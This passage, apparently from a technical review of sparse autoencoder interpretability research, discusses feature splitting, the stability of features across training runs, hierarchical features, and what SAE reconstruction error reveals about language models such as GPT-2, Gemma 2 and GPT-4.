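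Other groups used SAEs to compare language models. One found that the larger of two OLMo models was better at using old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and colleagues also looked for features that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, in the kind of data developers use for training. People often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. This is close to an audit, because developers might not have thought to check for either preference. Peng and colleagues only propose further uses of this kind, including looking for unknown ways in which models stereotype people.

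Their other main example is a 2025 study at Anthropic, which used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model had finished the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model planned the rhyme before it began the second line, and further experiments that changed the model's activity supported this. The precision of the "rabbit" feature mattered because a feature for animals in general would not have shown that the model was planning a particular rhyme.

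Peng and colleagues also explain why discovery can tolerate unreliable features. A feature that responds to only half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it may still be good enough to give a researcher the idea of studying protests. Someone can then read all the headlines, mark the ones about protests and compare their engagement with that of the other headlines. This check doesn't need the SAE, and if the feature's label was wrong, a prediction based on it would probably fail.

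This check works only if the researcher uses new data. If a dictionary has 10,000 features and none is related to engagement, about 500 will still appear to predict it at the usual 5% significance level. Testing those 500 on new headlines would eliminate most of them. Researchers can't check for concepts the SAE missed in this way, because they have no feature that would lead them to those concepts, so this kind of discovery can't provide safety by enumeration.

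Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. Someone worried about deception, for example, can name it in advance and would do better to train a probe or compare averages. The division between known and unknown concepts is also less clear-cut than it seems, because Jørgensen and Hansen steered known concepts fairly well, and Peng and colleagues cite other positive results for known concepts and do not rule out more.

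### Whether the view can fail

A critic can object that nothing would count against this view. If a feature responds to the wrong passages, the researcher changes its label. If no label fits, the researcher trains a larger dictionary, and if that doesn't help, tries a different kind of SAE. Barwich made a similar complaint about defenders of the grandmother cell. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible and falsifiable claims.

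The objection is right that no experiment can refute the general view, because "use whatever coordinates help" is advice. But a researcher who recommends a particular dictionary for a particular task makes a claim that an experiment can refute, provided they name the task and the standard of success before seeing the results.

A feature fails at a task if a simpler method does it better. By that standard, the labelled SAE features in AxBench failed as detectors, because counting words worked better. Steering with a feature also fails if a random direction of the same length has the same effect. For discovery, a dictionary would fail if its hypotheses held up on new data no more often than those from a language model without an SAE.

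Showing that a feature outperforms the alternatives does not establish that the model itself uses it. Following Hu and colleagues, someone who claims that it does should predict what will change and what will stay the same if the feature is removed. If the behaviour continues without the feature, the feature may be only an indicator, like the light on Thomas and French's food-serving machine.

Finally, conclusions about the model should not depend on which good dictionary the researcher used, just as the later unit receives 7 in either set of coordinates. Suppose a second dictionary rebuilt the rhyming model's activation vectors equally well. It would not need a feature for "rabbit", since several other features might jointly carry the same information. But if the second dictionary gave no sign that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, the researchers would have to find out which dictionary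 was misleading, even if both were useful.

The pragmatic view thus does not make two of the five localist claims, fixed inventory and completeness. But a researcher who names a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly, and expects the name to hold for new text, still assumes that the feature's meaning can be read in isolation.

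## Whether there is one correct list of features

If a network had a fixed list of concepts with one direction for each, researchers who trained several SAEs on the same layer should keep finding the same features. Two dictionaries of the same size should agree, and a larger dictionary should keep a smaller one's features and add concepts the smaller one had no room for. Neither prediction fully holds, but some of the failures come from how SAEs work, and those failures are weak evidence about the network.

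### One feature becomes three

The standard example of *feature splitting* comes from the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII characters. A broad mathematics feature likewise split into features for particular branches. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for certain chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

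If there is one fixed list of features, a larger dictionary should add some, such as those for chemical elements, because a smaller one may be too short to include them. Splitting is harder to explain, because base64 counts as one concept or three depending on the dictionary size the researchers chose. It is also odd that the general feature disappears. A person who learns to tell labradors from poodles keeps the concept of a dog, and a large dictionary has room for the general feature as well as the specific ones.

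*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) traces the disappearance to the training objective. Suppose a network has one direction for dogs and another, at right angles to it, for what distinguishes labradors from other dogs. A labrador token has an activation vector that extends by 1 along each direction. A dictionary with both directions reconstructs this vector with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with one activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower if the labrador feature represents both "dog" and "labrador". If every breed has such a feature, a separate feature for dogs in general is unnecessary. If only some breeds do, the general dog feature does not activate for those breeds, which is called feature absorption.

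Dorrell also derives a condition that every pair of features in an optimal dictionary must meet. It uses the *cosine similarity* of two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For features A and B, B's score on a token is its activation minus its average activation, divided by that average, so the score is −1 whenever B is off. The cosine similarity of A and B, with its sign reversed, must lie between B's lowest and highest scores on the tokens where A is off.

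Suppose B is on for a tenth of all tokens, with strength 1, whether or not A is on. Its average is 0.1, so it scores −1 when off and (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 9 when on. Any cosine similarity between A and B then meets the condition. Suppose instead that A is the dog feature and B is the labrador feature. Whenever the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is off too, so B's only score then is −1. The condition now requires a cosine similarity of exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical. A dictionary with separate features for dogs and labradors is therefore never optimal, because some small change would lower its loss.

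This argument applies whether or not the network has a direction for dogs, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Nor is it evidence that the network represents base64 as three concepts.

Splitting also has no natural end. If a token activates two features that point in different directions, a single feature pointing straight at its activation vector would rebuild it at a lower penalty. With an unlimited dictionary, one of the best solutions has a feature for every data point, which is the outcome Gao warned about. Data points can share a feature only if they lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant vector, and points very close to that vector need no feature. In a test with data in the shape of a cross, an SAE with 30 features used only four, one for each arm. A language model's activation vectors are unlikely to share so few directions. If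 the network builds each vector by adding several concepts in varying strengths, almost every token has its own direction, and splitting could continue long after the dictionary had a feature for every concept.

The number of features also depends on whether the SAE allows negative activations. Usually it doesn't, so a quantity that varies in both directions may need two features that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows that, when λ is small, a single quantity gets one feature if it is active on fewer than half of the tokens and two if it is active on more. Dorrell cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that fits this result. They found opposite pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when they used a design that allows negative activations.

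The theory describes the best possible dictionary under the λ penalty, which a real encoder may not reach. Dorrell therefore checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used to train the SAE, no pair broke the condition. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so a dictionary that is optimal for one body of text may not be optimal for another. A top-k SAE has no λ penalty, but merging two features frees one of its k places for another feature, so it probably has a similar tendency to split.

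### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is a finer version of what a smaller one had. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 300 million tokens for each. Each SAE had twice as many features as the one before, from 768 up to 98,304.

Their method, *SAE stitching*, adds a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller dictionary's sum and measures the change in squared error. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 1) and the smaller SAE rebuilds it as (1, 0), an error of 1. A feature that contributes (0, 1) reduces the error to 0 because it supplies information the smaller SAE missed. A feature that contributes (1, 0) gives (2, 0) and raises the error to 2 because the sum now includes the same information twice. Leask and colleagues call the first kind *novel* features and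 the second kind *reconstruction* features.

There are too many combinations of features to test them all, so the researchers used cosine similarity instead. In GPT-2, a feature from the larger dictionary usually raised the error if its cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller one was above 0.7, and usually lowered it otherwise. They found the same pattern, with a threshold of 0.4, in two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 features. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so the boundary between new and refined features is approximate.

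Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error was 2.70 on text where this feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary apparently had no feature for the phrase, not even a broader one that covered it.

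For reconstruction features, the researchers removed the similar features from the smaller dictionary before inserting those from the larger one. By adding novel features and then swapping the rest, they converted the 768-feature dictionary into the 1,536-feature one, and continued in this way up to 12,288 features. The additions increased the average number of active features per token, while the swaps reduced it. The larger dictionaries therefore represented much of the same information with fewer active features, as Dorrell's theory would predict.

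Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but it does not rule out a fixed list of features. The error fell from 2.72 in the smallest dictionary to 1.14 in the largest, and was still falling when the dictionary size last doubled. A defender of a fixed list can say that all eight dictionaries were too small, and Leask and colleagues tested none as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which is harder for the defender to explain. These features were combinations, which a list of indivisible concepts should not contain.

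### Taking the Einstein feature apart

An SAE can learn from any set of vectors, including the directions of another SAE, in which case Leask and colleagues call it a *meta-SAE*. They trained one on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 directions of its own and rebuilt each original direction from about four of them on average.

Many of the parts made sense. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that the labels were informative, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared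 with 20% expected from guessing. The test was slightly easier than it should have been, because the label of each part summarised every feature that contained it, including the feature being tested.

The parts also resembled the features of a small dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. A small dictionary represents Einstein through a few general properties that occur together, much as Barlow's cardinal cells represent a grandmother, while a large dictionary has a single unit for him. This suggests that making a dictionary larger can bring it closer to a grandmother-cell code.

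Leask and colleagues conclude that the features of larger dictionaries can often be divided further. This is well supported as a claim about geometry, although the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest may be specific to Einstein and have no simpler parts. It is less clear that the network treats Einstein as a combination of parts. Its direction for him might overlap with its direction for science because the two subjects have similar effects on the next word, even if later layers always use the Einstein direction as a whole. Testing this would require changing the parts separately and seeing whether the model responds to each.

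The parts are no better candidates for a canonical list. The meta-SAE also learned to use as few parts as possible, so a larger one might have split "science and scientists" into physics and chemistry. No single dictionary size proved best in practice, either. Leask and colleagues tried to use the single most useful feature from each GPT-2 dictionary to answer questions about text from eight data sets, such as whether a product review was positive. Accuracy rose with dictionary size for some data sets but not for others.

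### Two runs, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights. If there were one correct list of features and training reliably found it, the starting weights would not change the list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), two SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features.

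Two training runs can show only whether a feature reappeared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each feature reappears by training 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and all were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

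The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but features varied widely. About 52% were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The stable features were also more important. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so the researchers compensated by switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic labels for unstable features often described spellings, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Labels for stable features more often described phrases or grammar, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. GPT-5, given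 only the labels of 100 features, identified which were stable with 88% accuracy.

A control experiment suggests that the stable features reflect something GPT-2 had learned. When the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic labels for the random network's features could still score well, so a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will reappear.

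### How runs can disagree about features and agree about the space

Two SAEs can represent the same information and have no features in common. Suppose some of a network's activity lies in a plane. One SAE learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so none of the features match.

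Yet both sets can rebuild every vector in the plane. The first rebuilds (2, 0) with an activation of 2 for the direction at 0 degrees. The second uses activations of 2 for the directions at 60 and 300 degrees:

2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 2 × (0.5, −0.87) = (2, 0)

The second set has a higher penalty for this vector, 4λ instead of 2λ, but a lower one for a vector at 60 degrees. If the activation vectors are spread evenly around the plane, the two sets do equally well on average, and the random start determines which one training produces. If the vectors cluster at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, as in the example with Arabic script, DNA and base64, the first set has a lower loss and every successful run should produce it.

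Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Few unstable directions reappeared individually in other runs, but together they spanned roughly the same space in each run. They effectively used 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable directions. That is still about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, and researchers cannot yet say what most of this space represents.

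The group also built an artificial data set with a known list of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the other 20, they found the plane but not the correct features within it. The features they learned there reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly. The experiment shows that sharing a space is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

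Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. By Gerasimov and colleagues' account, they argue that several sets of directions can describe a concept with several dimensions equally well. Disagreement between runs is therefore to be expected. Lim and colleagues point out a parallel in neuroscience, where sets of neurons with different preferences can produce the same overall geometry of population activity.

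### Crowded features and larger data sets

Lim and colleagues looked for a way to predict from a single run which features are stable. They trained top-k SAEs with 8,192 features on a small language model, Pythia-70m, using three random starts for each setting. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. Of six measurements, the best predictor was *crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When they compared a random stable feature with a random unstable one, the stable feature was more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency, the obvious alternative, identified the stable feature 61% of the time.

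The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices, as in the plane. Crowded features might seem stable only because a crowded region always contains some direction close enough to pass the matching threshold. Lim and colleagues therefore compared when the matched features were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. For the second-best match it was at most 0.03, so the runs had found the same feature, not just a neighbour.

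This suggests that a group of similar features is not necessarily arbitrary. It is still compatible with the explanation based on shared spaces, which concerns the features that fail to match. Split features should also be crowded, since three base64 features presumably point in similar directions. If so, different runs may often split a concept in the same way, though Lim and colleagues did not test this.

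More training data also makes features more reproducible, but reproducibility improves more slowly than reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on the full 500 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the full run. But in one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the full run after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that training has settled on a particular set of features.

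Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, if four conditions hold, an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that all the best solutions share the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, as in the example of the plane, adding data cannot determine which one an SAE learns.

The studies give very different figures for agreement, partly because they use different tests and different kinds of SAE.

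| SAEs compared | Test for a match | Features that match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, λ penalty, same dictionary size | Cosine similarity above 0.7 with any direction in the other dictionary | 94% |
| GPT-2 small, top-k with k = 64 | At least 0.7, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Pythia-70m, top-k with k = 64 | At least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Pythia-70m, top-k with k = 256 | The same | 3% |
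| Llama 3 8B, different random starts | One-to-one pairing that compares encoders as well as decoders | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | One-to-one pairing, above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder | 29% |

The 94% comes from Leask and colleagues, whose paper is best known for casting doubt on a canonical list. Their SAEs used the λ penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues confirm that such SAEs are more stable, and in one of theirs, 81% of the features were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But that SAE accounted for less of the variance in the activation vectors than the top-k design did (83% compared with 89%).

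The 3% figure is low partly because 69% of the features in the dictionaries with k = 256 never became active. Still, only about 16% of the active features were stable. Gerasimov's and Lim's groups kept the training text in the same order in all their comparisons. Agreement would probably be lower if the order varied too.

### Hierarchies and steadier designs

Defenders of a single correct list can reply that feature splitting follows a real hierarchy. "Digits in base64", for example, is a kind of "base64". A small dictionary shows the upper levels of this tree, and a large one shows the lower levels. On this view there is one correct tree, and the size of the dictionary determines which part of it researchers see.

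*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both sides. They studied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and looked for pairs in which one feature was active on at least 70% of the tokens that activated another. When the broader feature was fairly specific, active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were a category and a member. For example, features for Reuters and CNN were each paired with a broader one for news media. But 87% of the narrower features were paired with a broader one that was not specific.

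The researchers also tested hierarchies that hold by definition, such as words starting with "st" within words starting with "s". For each group of words, they chose the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the group. If the SAE preserved the hierarchy, the tokens that activate the "st" feature would be a subset of those that activate the "s" feature. This happened in only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs. In 39% of the pairs, both groups had the same feature, and in 29%, the tokens that activated the narrower group's feature were not a subset of those that activated the broader group's. Words starting with "tw" came under "w" instead of "t", apparently because the features responded to a letter near the start of a word, not only to the first letter.

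The SAE itself can also make features look like a family. In artificial data with overlapping groups but no hierarchy, Zhang and colleagues found that features for the inner groups also covered most of the outer ones, more than the other way round. These tests looked for hierarchies within a single dictionary and did not follow features from a small dictionary to a large one. They show that SAE features form some sensible families, but a researcher can't assume that a family of features corresponds to a family of concepts in the network.

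The hierarchy reply also changes the claim from one correct list of features to one correct tree. If Dorrell is right, an ordinary SAE cannot keep a general feature alongside the specific ones, so no single dictionary could show the tree. A tree also raises the question about toast again, because someone has to say where its branches end, and dictionaries whose features keep splitting do not provide a stopping point.

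Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls and introduced by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), are designed to keep general features. Training requires a small first group of features to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues used groups of roughly 500, 1,500, 3,600, 7,700 and 16,000 features. Because the first 500 have to work without the others, a general dog feature cannot be replaced by a long list of breed features outside that group. This directly addresses the cause of splitting, but researchers still choose the group sizes, and different sizes might give different levels.

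Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features. Its stable share was 72%, compared with 52% for the ordinary top-k design, but it explained slightly less variance.

Archetypal SAEs are designed more directly for stability. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tie each direction to typical examples in the training data, so the random start affects the result less. They developed the method for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but could not get competitive reconstructions.

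Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to get stable features without a new training objective. They pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the activation vectors almost as well. But during the brief training, some features drifted towards directions that reappeared less often. These less stable directions seem to help with reconstruction, so a list limited to stable features may be incomplete.

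### What each side can conclude

The critic can conclude that no SAE dictionary so far is the one correct list of the network's features, because which features appear depends on the size of the dictionary, the number of features allowed to be active at once, the training text and, for some features, chance.

These experiments are evidence against SAEs as a way to find canonical units, but they leave open whether such units exist. The artificial data with a crowded plane had a correct list of features, and the SAEs still produced different lists. If an optimal dictionary splits general concepts regardless of what the network does, splitting is not evidence that the network lacks a correct list.

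The stable features are evidence that the directions are real variables. They recur across dozens of runs, matter for the model's predictions and mostly disappear when the model's weights are random. But reproducibility doesn't make them canonical, because SAEs with the same design, size and training text share the same biases and could all split base64 in the same three ways. To support a claim about the network's own units, the features would have to be stable across dictionary sizes and designs as well as random starts. For unstable features, someone who thinks the directions are real can at most say that the space they span is real, which gives up the idea of one concept per direction for that part of the network's activity.

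Much of this was to be expected on the pragmatic view, which never required a unique dictionary. But the results mean that a researcher who bases a claim about a model on one feature has to repeat the analysis with another random start and another dictionary size.

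## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Stitching showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the completeness claim is that a large enough dictionary describes everything the network represents. Researchers can test this claim by examining what SAEs leave out and how that changes as the SAEs get larger. An SAE's *reconstruction error* is the activation vector minus the rebuilt one, e = h − ĥ. Researchers also call it *dark matter*, though the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the literature uses that name for several different quantities.

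### Two ways to measure the error

One measure is *unexplained variance*, the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance between h and its mean. A score of 0% means perfect reconstruction, and 100% means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

The other measure is the rise in the model's prediction loss. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace h with ĥ at one layer, and record how much the average loss goes up.

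The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is either 10 or −10, and later layers don't use it. Unit 2 is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and later layers use it to choose between "are" and "is", giving the right word a probability of 0.9. An SAE that rebuilds unit 1 perfectly but always returns 0 for unit 2 misses only about 1% of the variance (1 out of 101). But the model now gives each verb a probability of 0.5, so its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69. An SAE that rebuilt only unit 2 would miss 99% of the variance without harming the predictions.

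Real models have something like unit 1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of the activation space that accounts for much of the vector's length but has little direct effect on the next token. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an unreviewed research log, reports a case in which explained variance improves with scale because the activations themselves vary more, even though the SAE preserves the model's behaviour less well.

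The measures agree better when researchers change only the size of the dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the two improved together in a regular way when the number of active features was fixed. There are exceptions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, attention-layer dictionaries of 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000.

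### A tenth of the compute

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. It was nearly perfect by the kind of score that Bricken and colleagues had used, because it avoided 98.2% of the damage that setting the activation vector to zero would do.

Setting the whole vector to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the intact model had a loss of 2.0 and the zeroed one a loss of 12.0, an SAE whose reconstruction gave a loss of 2.2 would score 98%. Yet 0.2 is a large difference between language models, because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. Gao and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstruction with models trained using less compute, and found that 10% of GPT-4's training compute would produce a model with the same loss. The SAE's errors thus reduced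 predictive ability about as much as training with a tenth of the compute would have, which doesn't mean that the dictionary captured a tenth of what GPT-4 knows.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the originals. In most of his tests, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions two to four times as much as the random points did, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose information that the model's predictions depend on.

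Later work weakened that conclusion. Real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random error mostly points in directions that later layers may not use. Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* used a fairer comparison, based on the difference between two real activation vectors, and SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. The loss gap in GPT-4 shows that the errors still matter, but there is little reason to think that SAEs are especially prone to dropping the important parts of an activation.

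### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error consists of, using 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the error e from the activation h, using 150,000 activation vectors, then tested it on another 97,000. They called the part of the error that the map predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*.

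Two made-up examples show why the division might be informative. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for the direction (0, 1), so the SAE rebuilds (3, 2) as (3, 0) and (1, 5) as (1, 0). The error is always the second number in h, so a table of weights predicts it exactly. Now suppose the dictionary has the feature, but the encoder ignores any strength below 1. Then a strength of 0.5 produces an error of 0.5, and a strength of 2 produces none. No single weight turns 0.5 into 0.5 and 2 into 0, so this error is nonlinear.

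Typically, about half of the error was linear, but the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and a weighted sum of the activations usually accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues also checked whether the linear part came only from reconstructions that were too short, as happens when an SAE shrinks its activations. If so, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and h would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

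They then compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active features. In the middle layers, linear error fell as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of total variance. Nonlinear error fell slightly in some other layers. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues interpret linear error as mostly features that the SAE has not learned yet, together with some denser activity, and nonlinear error as mostly mistakes that the SAE introduces. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Putting either part back into the reconstruction reduced the model's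 loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so nonlinear error also harms the model's performance.

A further test used artificial activation vectors made from an SAE's reconstructions, so the researchers knew every feature in them. They added noise to the vectors to imitate dense activity, or to the SAE's reconstructions of them to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But a similar test on sums of random directions failed. The interpretation therefore depends on real activation vectors being similar to sums of SAE features, which is part of what a critic disputes.

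### Whether the error levels off

Gao and colleagues found that the error of their SAEs did not seem to be heading for zero. Their results fitted a curve much better when they included a constant, an amount of error that remains however many features the dictionary has. For GPT-4 with 128 active features per token, their formula works out at

unexplained variance ≈ 2.14 × n^(−0.221) + 0.177

where n is the number of features. One million features would leave about 28% unexplained, and 16 million about 23%. Another sixteenfold increase, to 256 million, would reduce this only to about 21%, and no dictionary would get below 18%. The constant is smaller when more features can be active at once.

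This limit describes how SAEs behave at the sizes Gao and colleagues tested. It can't be a strict limit on all dictionaries, because one of unlimited size could memorise every data point. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant may come from activity with another kind of structure, or from unstructured noise, which a dictionary could reduce only extremely slowly.

### Dense features

The dictionary may fail to reconstruct information that is present nearly all the time. Sparse features suit concepts that rarely occur, such as Arabic script. But to predict full stops, a model needs information about its position in the sentence at every token. A feature for this would be active almost constantly, and in a top-k SAE it would take up one of the k places at nearly every token.

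SAEs learn some *dense features*, which Sun and colleagues define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. These features come from something in the model, though many researchers had suspected a fault of training and some had added penalties to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the space that the dense features span from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equally large set of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features as before.

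Some of these features have identifiable functions. Sun and colleagues found features that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, near the end of the model, raised or lowered the probability that the next token would start with a particular letter. One pair closely tracked how uncertain the model's next-token prediction was, and removing the pair made the prediction more certain.

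Penalizing dense features therefore makes a dictionary look tidier by removing part of what the network represents. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features. They think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and others may span the right space without matching the model's own variables. So SAEs can reconstruct some dense activity, but not always with features that a person can interpret.

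### What the error does not show

A low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that the features are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for vectors that all lie along one line. Take the vector (2, 0) and two features with the directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995). Each is almost perpendicular to the vector, but with activations of 10 their sum is exactly (2, 0). Removing one of them leaves (1, 9.95), an error five times as long as the original vector. The λ penalty would discourage this solution because the activations add up to 20 instead of 2, but a top-k SAE has no such penalty. Infinitely many top-k SAEs reconstruct this kind of data perfectly, and some of them have no similar directions.

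Good reconstruction also does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs reconstruct the activations of models with random weights about as well as those of trained models.

The dictionary can also lack a concept that leaves little trace in the error. According to Dorrell, an optimal dictionary can leave a concept in the error if the concept varies widely while each feature in the dictionary is off. If the dictionary has a feature for dogs, "labrador" doesn't meet this condition, because labradors appear only when dogs do. The optimal dictionary instead tilts its dog feature towards the labrador direction. The feature then reconstructs the average dog more accurately but no longer represents dogs in general, and someone who searched the error for missing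 concepts would not find the whole labrador direction.

### Three explanations for what is missing

The remaining error could come from features that SAEs have not found yet, structure that no sum of a few directions can express, or faults in the encoder, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | As the dictionary grows | What else should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
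| Features not yet found | Error keeps falling as rarer concepts get features | More training text, and fewer features that never activate |
| Structure that a sparse sum cannot express | Error falls more and more slowly, or levels off | More active features per token, or parts other than single directions |
| Faults of the encoder | Error levels off, even if the dictionary has all the right directions | A better encoder for the same dictionary |

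The first explanation, missing features, accounts for at least some of the error. Linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally get features only in larger dictionaries. Most features in their largest dictionary never activated, but Gao and colleagues reduced that share to 7% in theirs by changing how training starts and adding a loss term that makes use of inactive features. But nonlinear error did not fall as dictionaries grew, and it should have if missing features were the whole explanation.

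To test the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks features one at a time for each vector, using the same number of active features. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder's poor selection of features from a finished dictionary is therefore not the main source of error.

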